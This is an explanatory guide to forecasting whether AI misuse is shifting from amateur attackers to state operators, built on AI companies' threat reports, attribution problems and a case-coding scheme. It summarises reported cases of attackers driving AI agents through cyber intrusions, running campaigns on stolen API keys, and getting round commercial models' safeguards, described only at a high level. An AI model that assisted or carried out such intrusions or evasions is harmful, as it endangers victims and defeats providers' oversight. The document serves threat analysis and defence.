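# How to forecast whether AI misuse is moving from low-skill amateurs to state operators

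## What AI misuse reports are and who the attackers are

A threat report is a published account, by a company or a government, of misuse that it found. AI companies usually write theirs as case studies that describe who held the accounts, what they wanted from the model, whom they targeted, how far they got and how the company responded. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, became the first AI laboratory to publish such reports in February 2024, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini, now publish them too. The reports have since come to cover a much wider range of misuse, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of harm, including scams, surveillance and weapons development. Reports have covered hacking and covert propaganda from early on, and in both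 areas an amateur and an intelligence service may do much the same thing.

The record doesn't fit very well with the common account that amateurs misused AI first and states followed once the tools got good. OpenAI's first report, written with Microsoft, was about state-affiliated groups. By September 2026, Anthropic's investigators were describing lone individuals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. So misuse could be moving from amateurs towards states, from states towards amateurs, or both at once. Telling which requires some background on what attackers do, who they are and how investigators find out.

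### What the two kinds of operation look like

A cyber operation is an attempt to break into, spy on, alter or disable someone else's computers or data. Its stages are together called the attack lifecycle, or "kill chain", after a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), divides an attack into four stages. In the survey stage, attackers collect information about the target and look for weak points. In the delivery stage, they get into a position to exploit a weak point, for instance by sending an email. In the breach stage, they gain unauthorised access. In the last stage, which the NCSC calls "affect", they look around, widen their access and do what they came to do, such as copying designs, redirecting payments or wiping machines.

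One of the NCSC's own cases is very ordinary. Attackers chose a system administrator at a well-known British organisation and researched the administrator's interests. They then sent an email about those interests to the administrator's private address, which led to a malicious document. The administrator opened it on a work computer, and it kept prompting for permission to run until the administrator clicked OK. Some days later the attackers had installed a remote-control tool and were collecting screenshots. They continued for nearly a week before the organisation's monitoring detected the outgoing data.

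The use of commodity tools is weak evidence that an attacker is unskilled. The NCSC distinguishes commodity tools, which anyone can get from the internet, from bespoke tools, which specialists build for a particular purpose. It finds that attackers of all skill levels tend to try commodity tools first. Bespoke tools also become commodity tools once someone discovers them in use, sometimes within days.

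Investigators who need finer categories use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The part covering ordinary company networks had 14 tactics until April 2026, when MITRE split defense evasion into stealth and defense impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The phrase "all 14 tactics" in a threat report refers to the older version.

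An influence operation is an effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it, and it need not involve hacking. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably Chinese in origin, whose users had ChatGPT produce comments and images blaming data centers for families' electricity bills. The operators posed as Americans and joined an argument that real Americans were already having. Hardly anyone outside their own network of accounts noticed. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI rated the two campaigns it described at 1 and 2 on the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

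### Who the attackers are

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022) sorts attackers mainly by motive. Thrill-seekers are curious amateurs who attack for satisfaction, mostly with widely available tools that require little skill. Hacktivists use similar tools for a political cause. They usually do little damage beyond harming a target's reputation, although some have caused physical or financial harm.

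Criminals want money. They vary more than any other group, from lone fraudsters to organised gangs with planning and support staff, and online markets let the less capable ones buy what they cannot make. Commercial contractors sell spyware, intrusions or propaganda to clients. Many advertise to the police, but the Canadian agency warns that some are not selective about their customers.

State services pursue geopolitical aims. They steal secrets, break into critical systems to prepare for a possible conflict, or try to shape public debate abroad. They have dedicated staff and can plan over long periods. Security researchers call the most skilled and persistent groups advanced persistent threats, or APTs. They usually reserve the label for states, though they occasionally apply it to a very skilled criminal gang.

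Investigators used to rely heavily on attackers' skill, money, patience and aims to tell amateurs from state operators. When they found months of groundwork, custom malware and no attempt to make money, they suspected a government, and they were often right. The research organisation RAND, which studies how to protect AI companies from theft, uses five levels of adversary capacity in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. An earlier RAND study, described in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, covers attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced national operations. At the top, RAND imagines the equivalent of roughly 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of what is public, working for years on a single operation with up to $1 billion.

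But skill and state backing are separate properties. A government without a strong programme can buy commercial tools or hire talent. Some governments work with private companies and organised criminals, and state hackers sometimes steal for money, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security points out. The data center posts came from a state-linked operation but had little effect. OpenAI judged that the people behind them were probably on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company. People can also work for a foreign state's operation without knowing it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, described researchers in Latin America who did honest work for an institute that Russian operatives secretly controlled.

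Anthropic traced an espionage operation, with targets including foreign governments, to Chinese-speaking operators probably living in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company. Anthropic noted that the group gathered material in line with state intelligence priorities, but that doesn't establish whether anyone in government had asked for it. The operators could be amateurs, aspiring contractors or state operators, so they are hard to place on a single scale from amateur to state. Because one person can be both low-skill and a state operator, it is clearer to ask about the two separately. A low-skill actor is a person or small group who could not have built or run the operation without AI or bought tools. A state operator works for a government directly or under contract.

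### How AI companies find misuse, and what they do about it

Attackers who use an AI company's models are its customers, or pretend to be, so its staff can look at what an account asked for, what the model produced and, where the model was running commands, what it did. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the routine. Leads come from automated detection tools, the team that enforces the company's rules, partners in the intelligence business and public sources. Many of the detection tools are classifiers, smaller models that flag suspicious requests. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who they were. They ban the accounts, use the findings to update the classifiers and rules, and pass information to governments or other companies when they think it relevant.

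A single request often tells an investigator little, since a system administrator and a thief may want the same script. OpenAI's investigators therefore look for patterns of behaviour over time, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to classify.

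The companies say they publish so that other developers, governments and the public can recognise the same tricks. That seems true, but they also choose what to publish, and Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. The companies also have interests in some of the subjects. CyberScoop observed that OpenAI, which has been raising money to build American data centers, is not neutral on foreign campaigns against data centers, but added that OpenAI had not claimed foreigners were driving the opposition. The accused sometimes respond. After OpenAI linked a self-described institute in Israel to Russian operators in August 2026, the institute disputed press coverage of the findings in an unsigned statement that did not address UNICEF's denial of any partnership with it, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed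 reputations* recounts.

Government agencies and incident responders, the specialists a victim calls in after a break-in, see the victim's side of an attack. They have the victim's logs, the malware left on the machines and the addresses the stolen data went to, so they can often establish the damage. They usually lack the attacker's conversations with the AI, so they may have to guess whether AI wrote a given piece of code. An AI company has those conversations but may know little about what happened afterwards. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the August 2026 case, in which the operators used ChatGPT mostly for promotional posts. The institute's articles came from elsewhere, and OpenAI could not determine how some real people in Israel were connected to it. In the Latin American operation that OpenAI exposed that October, in *Disrupting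 AI-enabled "false front" operations*, its investigators mostly saw the operators' reports to their own superiors and little of the propaganda.

Google is one of the few publishers that can draw on both incident response and activity on its own AI model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) uses the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and activity seen in Gemini. Still, no publisher sees everything. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different points in their work. Some attackers also avoid using their own accounts. Anthropic investigated a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from paying customers, which made the traffic look like the customers' own.

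### Attribution, open-weight models and agents

Attribution is the judgement of who is behind an operation, and careful publishers state how confident they are in it. The evidence is mostly mundane. OpenAI (2025) tied a group of accounts to known hacking groups partly because someone had registered an account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The users also wrote in Chinese and were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry, which was consistent with that attribution. In a later case, OpenAI found an account sharing images with an older Chinese operation but judged this "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection". Attackers can also plant false clues, for example by using a tool that people associate with another group. AI has made skill a weaker clue, and Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable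 signal of who is behind an operation". An analyst who still treats skill as a sign of a state will count some well-equipped amateurs as state operators and mistakenly find a trend towards states.

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine what it does, can be downloaded by anyone and run on their own machines. Its maker has no user accounts to monitor or ban, and anyone running the model can try to remove its safeguards. If attackers shifted towards these models, AI companies would report less misuse even though nothing had improved. Because the makers can't monitor use, it is also hard to know how far attackers have already shifted. There is some evidence that criminals still want commercial products. Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, an underground service that claimed to have its own independent model, was really running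 on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had got around.

An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as running commands or opening files, and uses the results to decide on the next step. A model on its own only produces output, so it needs scaffolding, the surrounding code and tools that let it act over many steps. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools. The agent then scanned networks, exploited weaknesses and moved between machines with little supervision, while humans gave strategic direction and controlled the final removal of data. Guru and colleagues gave this group the maximum on Anthropic's 0 to 100 risk score. The group used no more techniques than dozens of medium-risk actors did, but its scaffolding set it apart. Scaffolding is software that people can copy, and by September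 2026 Anthropic's investigators were finding the same way of working among every class of attacker they looked at.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, now assumes that every threat actor uses AI somehow, as quoted in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. Counting who uses it has therefore become close to useless. There is still disagreement about who gains most from it. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported Google's worry about attackers with few resources, but states also have AI, and more resources to combine it with.

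### Who would act on the answer

If the growth is in low-skill actors with good tools, a defender with a limited budget, such as a hospital's head of security, should spend most of it on basics like fast software updates, strict limits on who can log in to what, and filtering of email and downloads. In 2016 the NCSC thought that such measures, applied consistently, would stop most attacks using commodity tools. For attacks using bespoke tools, it advised defenders to assume the attackers will get in, and to spend on detecting them once they have. AI is making this distinction less clear, because an amateur's agent may now do work that used to be bespoke. A hospital facing thousands of such amateurs therefore needs close monitoring too, even if it is an unlikely target of espionage.

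Policymakers need different tools for state operators than for amateurs and criminal gangs. Sanctions, expulsions and diplomatic pressure require a government to target and attribution strong enough to defend in public. Against a teenager or a gang, the more useful tools are policing, help for small organisations that cannot defend themselves, and possibly rules on which models companies release and to whom. The distinction matters most for open-weight releases. States can probably get capable models whatever the rules are, so restricting these releases makes most sense if the people who gain from them have no other way to get such models.

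Which safeguards an AI developer should build first depends on whether misuse is moving from amateurs to state operators. Blocking harmful requests as they arrive should work best on people who depend on the model and don't know how to disguise what they want. Anthropic does this on its most capable models, and runs a programme that verifies security professionals who have legitimate uses for riskier requests. State operators are more likely to come back with new accounts, split the work among several companies' models or try to steal a model. If they are the main concern, developers should put more into human investigators, sharing information with government agencies and securing model weights.

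## Deciding exactly what to forecast

"Misuse is shifting from amateurs to state operators" is too vague for any future report to prove wrong. It could mean that states have begun to do things before amateurs do, that they make up a growing share of cases, that the most advanced state operation has pulled ahead of the best amateur one, or that the gap between the groups is changing. Some of these can be true while others are false, as happened in 2026.

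### Four meanings of "shift"

Whether state operators or criminals seem to be first to misuse AI in a new way depends on which milestone a forecaster tracks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. But when Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 on the first zero-day exploit it believed had been built with AI, the person behind it was a criminal. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.)

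The states' share of cases can rise even when amateurs account for most of the increase. Suppose investigators find 80 amateur cases and 20 state cases one year, then 300 and 100 the next. The states' share has risen from 20% to 25%, yet amateurs account for 220 of the 300 extra cases. Reports of a shift towards states and of a surge in amateur misuse could both be right. It also matters what people count. Anthropic's analysis counts 832 banned accounts, but one operation may use many accounts, or none of its own if it runs on stolen keys.

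Comparing the most advanced case in each group relies on a single case on each side, so one new case can change the answer. In September 2026, the answer would have depended on which of the two main publishers you used. Google's most striking example, according to the security news site CyberInsider, was a criminal who used several AI agents to build and launch a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. A China-linked espionage group in the same report got no further than trying to build its agent. Anthropic's most extensive case that month was a Russian espionage operator whose agents rebuilt their malware whenever a security product caught it. Growth in the number of amateurs also makes it more likely that one of them does something exceptional, even if the typical amateur is no better than before.

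The gap between the groups can be measured as a difference in capability or as the time one takes to catch up with the other. Anthropic caught the Chinese campaign in September 2025, and by spring 2026 a lone French-speaking hacktivist was directing sub-agents to do reconnaissance and review code. If the two are comparable, which is debatable, the delay was six to eight months. The gap can shrink even while both groups improve and states account for a growing share of cases.

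### Three rival pictures

One possibility is that amateurs experiment with AI misuse first and states follow. This idea comes more from how people phrase the question than from any named analyst, but there is a decent argument for it. An amateur loses little when an AI company bans an account. An intelligence service that types its plans into a foreign company's model gives that company's investigators a record of them, so it has a reason to wait until it can run a good model privately. Evidence for this pattern would be techniques that appear first in criminal cases and months later in state ones. The AI-built zero-day could be the start of such a sequence. The first joint report by Microsoft and OpenAI, which was about state groups, and the Chinese campaign of 2025 both count against the pattern as a general rule.

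In a second picture, states use new techniques first and less capable attackers adopt them later. Anthropic warned in November 2025 that "less experienced and resourced groups" could now potentially mount large attacks of the same kind, as the trade news site MSSP Alert reported. By September 2026, the same way of working had turned up among every class of attacker, and Anthropic pointed to public frameworks such as PentAGI, which give anyone who downloads them much of the same scaffolding.

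That fits the prediction without establishing that anyone copied the Chinese group, because people with similar models and the same public tools could arrive at the same design independently. Some techniques also spread from criminals. Google expects other attackers to imitate TeamPCP, the criminal group that released its own malware as open source, according to Townsend. Better evidence for trickle-down would be several distinctive designs that each appeared first in state cases and later elsewhere, while repeated cases of criminals using a design first would count against it.

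Some analysts think that states will keep their lead even as their techniques spread. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, comes close to this view, arguing that AI has only refined what Russia and China could already do. But it also argues, citing the security company CrowdStrike, that AI has helped mid-skilled groups most. Criminal gangs and North Korean operators know enough to check a model's output, and they previously lacked the staff to work fast. Less skilled people often miss mistakes in AI-written code. On this view, mid-skilled groups are catching up with the most capable states, while amateurs are not.

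The commentary dates from after April 2026, and its judgement that autonomous attacks were "largely aspirational" no longer holds. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reported Google's announcement in November that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". The commentary's claim that AI speeds up old methods without inventing new ones has held up better. In Matthews's article, Google's John Hultquist says attackers are still mostly exploiting known flaws that nobody has fixed.

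The case for a lasting state lead is stronger if it rests on things that AI does not supply, such as patience, secrecy and knowledge of whom to target. A state service may learn from informants or intercepted calls which engineer matters, and it can stay in a network for a year without needing to make money from it. The Russian operator that Anthropic described broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests connected with Ukraine, and spent days working out the design of a stolen drone vision system. A thief in a hurry would probably do neither. Autonomous tools may also be a handicap for anyone who wants to stay hidden. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that the tools Google found gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces. The argument would be much weaker if amateurs began to stay hidden for months,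 or to choose targets whose value only a specialist would recognise.

The third picture is levelling. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. The same month, ITPro quoted Hultquist as warning that agents were creating "a scaled, faster adversary". Some reporters went a little further. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* said state hackers had lost the skill advantage that set them apart. Townsend compared the reach of the criminal in Google's six-hour case to that of groups affiliated with nation states, while ITPro's summary of the same finding mentioned only larger groups with more resources.

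The accounts from Anthropic and Google cover labour, tools, scale and speed. States could still lead in secrecy and choice of target, so the levelling and state-lead pictures can both be true if they describe different abilities. One could test levelling by removing every clue to identity from a set of case descriptions and asking experienced analysts to sort them into state and non-state. If the analysts do no better than chance when they see only tools and scale, that supports levelling. If they do well once they also see the targets and how long the attacker stayed hidden, states still have something that other attackers lack.

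### Rewriting a vague question

The starting question is "Will AI misuse shift from amateurs to state operators?" To settle it, people who disagree about the answer must first agree on a date, a source, a threshold and a rule for disputed attribution.

A forecaster first has to define "shift." One reasonable measure is the share of misuse carried out by state operators, and hacking by AI agents is a category narrow enough that incidents can be counted. Comparing states with everyone else is easier than comparing them with low-skill amateurs, because investigators can rarely establish whether a given criminal could have managed without AI. The question becomes "Will state operators carry out most hacking operations that use AI agents?"

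Companies may describe an operation months after it took place. Anthropic's September 2026 report, for example, covers activity as far back as December 2025. Publication dates are easier to check than the dates of the operations themselves, so the question should cover operations that a company first describes during 2027, whenever they took place.

The answer to a forecast question should come from the companies' own websites rather than from news stories, which can change even simple facts. Google's page on its November findings is dated Monday 16 November, but Mancini (2026), in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, says the company issued its warning on Tuesday. That one-day difference could change the answer to a question that closes at midnight on Monday.

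"Fully autonomous" is too vague a threshold for a forecast question. Mancini quotes Google as saying that attackers' tools scan software updates and build attacks "all without human involvement". In the same article, Google's analysts put the threat at Stage 5 of their scale, where AI carries out several stages of an attack and at least one human operator is involved. Both can be right if a person sets the tool up and it then runs alone, but people would disagree about whether such an attack had no human involvement. It is safer to base the threshold on details normally found in published case studies. An operation could qualify if AI agents worked against a real victim in at least three of the NCSC's four stages (survey, delivery, breach and affect), regardless of who picked the victim.

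Publishers sometimes change how they attribute an operation. Anthropic called the group behind the 2025 campaign "Chinese state-sponsored" when it first reported the case, and in September 2026 it called the same campaign "suspected state-sponsored". The rule has to specify whether "suspected" is enough and whose wording counts on what day. It also has to specify whether the total includes operations that nobody has attributed. Including them biases the answer towards no, since some will be state operations that nobody recognised, but forecasters know about that bias in advance.

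The result is much longer than the original:

> Will state operators have carried out more than half of the qualifying cyber operations that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI first describe on their own websites in 2027? An operation qualifies if AI agents worked against a real victim in at least three of the NCSC's four stages. It counts as a state's if the company that first published it calls it state-sponsored, even with "likely" or "suspected", or links it to a group that a government has publicly tied to a state body. We use the company's wording on 31 December 2027, regardless of any denial by the accused. All other qualifying operations, including unattributed ones, count as non-state. If fewer than ten operations qualify, the question is void.

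It helps to test a question like this on old cases before forecasting, such as those Anthropic and Google published in September 2026. Four are clearly non-state: Google's six-hour criminal, the French-speaking hacktivist, a Russian-speaking thief who attacked AI companies, and the criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The Changsha group with the two undergraduates is harder to place. Anthropic stops short of calling it state-sponsored, and the intrusions its members carried out by hand all targeted victims inside China. It is non-state under the rule.

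The remaining case is the Russian espionage operator, which the rule doesn't clearly cover. Anthropic says only that its attribution is "consistent with public reporting" that links the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The rule should say that this is enough, in which case one of the six is a state operation. The rule also needs to say how to count the ShinyHunters case, because Anthropic found several separate clusters and judged them part of one overall operation. The simplest fix is to follow the publisher's grouping. The trial result is no by a wide margin, so a yes in 2027 would be a notable change.

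### How such questions fail

A question that depends on one company's next report can be impossible to settle, because companies publish when they choose to. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, and the next in that series came in September 2026. If someone had asked in November 2025 whether Anthropic's next report, due by June 2026, would include a criminal using agents, no report would have appeared in time to settle the question, even though criminals were using agents at the time. Naming several publishers makes such a gap less likely, and the minimum of ten operations covers the case where one happens anyway. Without that minimum, a year without reports would count as a no, and forecasters would partly be predicting when companies publish.

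Another common mistake is to treat "state-linked" as "state-directed", or even to assume that attackers who speak a country's language work for its government. According to Otto, the people behind the automated attack that Google described in November 2026 were "Russian-speaking". A day later Stevenson (2026), in *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack*, called them Russian actors, beneath a picture that included Vladimir Putin. But many Russian speakers don't work for Russia, and one group in Anthropic's September report, which sold fake access to Claude, spoke both Russian and Ukrainian. Matthews described the November attackers as criminals, and the system's operator seems to have been most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A question about "Russian AI attacks" could have resolved either way depending on which article the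 judge had read.

Some forecasting questions are about events that have already happened. For example, the answer to "Will state hackers use AI?" was yes by February 2024. Thresholds now become outdated within months, so question writers should check each question against the latest reports on the day it opens.

That check has to be exact, because it is also easy to think someone has crossed a threshold when they haven't. In September 2026, according to CyberInsider, Google had not seen anyone run a fully autonomous system that both found zero-day flaws and used them on real targets. The system Google described in November attacked n-day flaws, which the software's maker already knows about and has patched. It studied software updates to learn which flaws they fixed, then attacked computers that hadn't installed them. Although it sounds like an autonomous zero-day system, a question about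 autonomous zero-day attacks would still have been open on that evidence.

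## Collecting the cases and scoring their sophistication

The trial run of the 2027 question used six cases from two publishers. Judging a trend takes far more cases, and whoever collects them has to record the same facts about each one, noting any that are unknown.

### Where the cases come from

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft publish most of the cases that include any detail about AI. Governments publish less about AI but often know more about the victims. The most useful official sources are Britain's NCSC, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, Ukraine's emergency response team CERT-UA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the American intelligence agencies, which publish a joint assessment each year.

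| Publisher | Start and rhythm | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From February 2024. A general edition every four months between October 2024 and February 2026, and reports on single operations, including two in August and October 2026 | Hacking, propaganda, scams and surveillance involving ChatGPT |
| Google | From January 2025, then November 2025 and February, May, September and November 2026 | Misuse of Gemini and other companies' tools, plus findings from incident response |
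| Anthropic | From March 2025, then August and November 2025 and September 2026 | Seven areas of harm involving Claude |
| Microsoft | From February 2024, with OpenAI. Since then mainly the annual Digital Defense Report and blog posts | State and criminal groups that attack its customers |
| NCSC | Assessments in January 2024 and May 2025 | How AI will change the threat to Britain |
| ANSSI | Annual, usually in spring | Attacks in France |
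| CERT-UA | Alerts as incidents happen | Attacks on Ukraine |
| ENISA | Annual, usually in autumn | Incidents across the European Union |
| American intelligence agencies | Annual, usually in spring | Foreign governments and criminal groups |

By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks of accounts. It published the cases of the Russian-run institute and the Latin American researchers separately, so anyone who reads only its general reports will miss them.

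Google's coverage of AI misuse has widened. According to Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience*, the January 2025 report showed state-sponsored groups from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran experimenting with models such as Gemini, mostly without bypassing the safeguards. The 2026 editions also cover criminals and other companies' tools, so any rise in Google's non-state cases may be partly due to the wider coverage. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, calls the series quarterly, but the gaps between editions in 2026 ranged from ten weeks to four months. Comparing case counts between consecutive editions is therefore a poor way to measure growth.

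Among government reports, the NCSC's two assessments are forecasts, so they add no cases, but they are a good record of what informed people expected. CERT-UA's alerts do add cases, such as the malware described in July 2025 that queried an open-weight model for commands while running. The annual overviews mostly assess whole countries or sectors, and are most useful for checking attribution and damage in cases described elsewhere.

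Each case's record should include its publisher. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a companion to the November findings, presents them together with a Google defence product. That is no reason to disbelieve the findings, but an analyst should check whether a trend holds when each publisher's cases are left out in turn.

### The coding sheet

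Each row of the sheet is one operation, and the sheet needs at least these columns:

| Column | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Operator skill | Low, middle, high or unknown, judged by what the people could have done without AI or bought tools |
| Sponsor | Government, paying client, criminal group, none or unknown |
| Level of AI use | 1 to 6, on the scale in the next part |
| Effect | For hacking: none, access, theft or damage, or unknown, with the number of victims. For propaganda: the Breakout Scale category |
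| Confidence of attribution | High, moderate, low or none, with the publisher's own wording |
| Date of activity | First and last known dates |
| Date of publication | Date of the first report, then of any later ones |

Skill is the hardest column to fill because AI can hide a lack of it. Mistakes that the operators left in are good evidence. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI described a Chinese-language phishing group as "technically competent but unsophisticated". Its members understood the encryption they were adding to their malware but still used a fixed key, and they sent emails with implausible contact details in the signature. "Middle" is a fair skill entry for this group. The same report covers a Russian-speaking malware developer who made many requests that needed deep knowledge of Windows, and others for chores such as generating passwords in bulk. The harder requests are better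 evidence of the developer's skill, since skilled people hand over chores too.

When a publisher only hints at a sponsor, the sponsor column should say "unknown" and the hint should go in a note, because a later report may settle the question. For example, OpenAI found that a set of Korean-language accounts overlapped with activity that the security company Trellix had described, and that the overlap was consistent with what researchers know of North Korean hackers, but it wrote that it could not make an attribution independently.

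The most common mistake in scoring effect is to enter "none" when the effect is unknown. OpenAI's hacking cases have an impact section, but in the October 2025 cases it covers what OpenAI did about the accounts and whether the model gave the attackers anything new. OpenAI could not see what the attackers did with the output elsewhere. Google's analysts had a better view of exploit_agent, the patch-reading system they described in November 2026, because they found stolen data on its server. But Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into, according to Matthews, so the evidence supports only an entry of "theft, number of victims unknown".

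The dataset needs separate columns for activity and publication dates because companies often publish months after the activity. One attacker whom Google described in November scanned organisations in Asia from late August to early October, so someone relying only on Riley's article could place a mostly third-quarter case in the fourth quarter. Plotting cases by activity date avoids a trend that reflects when companies publish, though the most recent months will always look too quiet because their reports haven't come out yet.

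Three cases show what analysts would miss by using the single "sophistication" score that many of them would prefer. Two are the phishing group and exploit_agent. The third comes from *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026), which reported that Chinese-speaking attackers had used Cairn, a free tool that coordinates AI agents, against at least 19 organisations.

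| Operation | Skill | Sponsor | AI level | Effect | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing group (OpenAI, October 2025) | Middle | Government, suspected | 2 | Unknown | Moderate |
| exploit_agent (Otto, November 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | 5 or 6 | Theft, number of victims unknown | Language only |
| Cairn attackers (Zorz, November 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | 5 | Access or data at 10 organisations | Language only |

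The phishing group probably served a government but made the most ordinary use of AI. The most automated operation was noisy and targeted French media and education websites. The Cairn attackers have the best-documented results, but nobody has publicly established how skilled they are. Adding up the columns would give all three cases middling scores and hide these differences.

People tend to call an operation sophisticated partly because a government is behind it. If the sponsor raises the score, state operations will come out as more sophisticated than amateur ones whatever the operators did, and the comparison will be circular. The scoring sheet avoids this only if scorers rate skill and AI use before looking at the attribution.

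### Levels of AI use and Google's stages

Six levels capture how much of the work attackers gave to AI:

1. People ask a model questions, for instance about a target or a software flaw.
2. They have it produce text or code, which they then use themselves.
3. They build a model into a tool or pipeline, such as a program that writes a different email to each recipient.
4. They have an agent carry out steps, and a human directs each one.
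5. Agents chain several stages together, while a human sets the targets and reviews the results.
6. The operation runs from start to finish with no human input after set-up.

The September 2026 edition of Google's scale of AI autonomy described a progression from simple prompting to AI-assisted automation and then to agentic operations, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026). On the scale used here, simple prompting corresponds to levels 1 and 2, automation to level 3, and agents working under human direction to levels 4 and 5. Going by Mancini's account, the Stage 5 that Google's analysts announced in November is close to level 5. That match is based on the descriptions of the two levels, so an analyst should compare the descriptions again if Google revises its scale.

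Google's stage describes the most advanced activity its analysts have seen, but the coding sheet needs a level for each operation. Riley reported that attackers in the same November edition used open-source frameworks to automate separate steps of live intrusions, which is about level 4. One of those frameworks, Cairn, can do more. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), a study from the security firm NorForge, reports that when Cairn is given a target and an objective, it coordinates agents that look for weaknesses and try to break in. The level should be based on what the attackers did with a tool in that case, because its advertised abilities don't show how they used it. For the same reason, the phishing group stays at level 2. Its members researched ways to automate mass emails with another company's model, but OpenAI could not confirm that they did so.

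exploit_agent gets "5 or 6" because of a small difference in wording. Otto reported that Google's analysts believed no human was in the loop at any stage of the intrusion. The sentence he quotes from Google covers only the discovery and exploitation of flaws. The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's network, and it is less clear who or what was running those. When a published account supports two levels, the sheet should carry both.

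Summaries at the top of reports are a bad basis for scoring. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse", with malware that changed its behaviour while running. Three months later, in its report on the last quarter of 2025, the group again described productivity gains in research, deception and malware development. By November 2026, Google was describing a critical inflection point. All three statements may be fair, but an analyst who scored their wording would see sophistication rise sharply, fall and rise sharply again.

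### The Breakout Scale

For propaganda, the effect column uses the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations who later joined OpenAI, published it through the Brookings Institution in 2020. Its categories are:

- **Category 1:** The messages stay in one community on one platform.
- **Category 2:** They reach several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms.
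- **Category 3:** They reach several communities on several platforms, but still only on social media.
- **Category 4:** Mainstream media repeat them.
- **Category 5:** Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat them.
- **Category 6:** They lead to a policy response or some other concrete action, or they include a call for violence.

A community here means a group of people who mostly follow and talk to one another. Twenty fake accounts praising each other are a single community, so an operation can post thousands of times and remain in Category 1. One article in a national newspaper can move a much smaller operation to Category 4. News coverage that exposes an operation shouldn't raise its category, because the journalists are not passing on its message.

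The six categories of spread do not correspond to the six levels of AI use. Riley reported that a commercial contractor was using Gemini to help build a platform designed to run more than 100,000 social media accounts. That is a lot of automation, but a platform under construction has no audience, so its spread can't be scored yet. By contrast, one person with a convincing forged document and no AI could reach Category 5. Recording AI use and spread in separate columns makes it possible to test whether operations that use more AI spread further, instead of assuming that they do.

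### Counting each operation once

At least four news articles, by Otto, Riley, Matthews and Mancini, cover exploit_agent, and all of them describe the same Google report. Companies also write about their own cases more than once. Anthropic has described the Chinese campaign of 2025 in a dedicated report, in its June 2026 study and again that September. These duplicates are easy to merge if the sheet has one row for each operation and lists every publication that describes it.

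Names cause more trouble, since each security company invents its own. The phishing group overlaps with one that Proofpoint calls UNK_DROPPITCH and Volexity calls UTA0388, and the two companies also use different names for its malware. According to Townsend, Google now calls the Iranian group APT42 "Calanque Ion" and the Chinese group APT24 "Ravine Castle". Keeping a list of aliases separate from the sheet saves a lot of rereading.

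The same actor can also appear in two cases that aren't duplicates. In 2025 OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed that year to the people behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. If the campaigns were separate, each needs its own row, with a shared label for the actor. The analyst can then count operations and actors separately, and see whether a rise in operations comes from more actors or from the same few.

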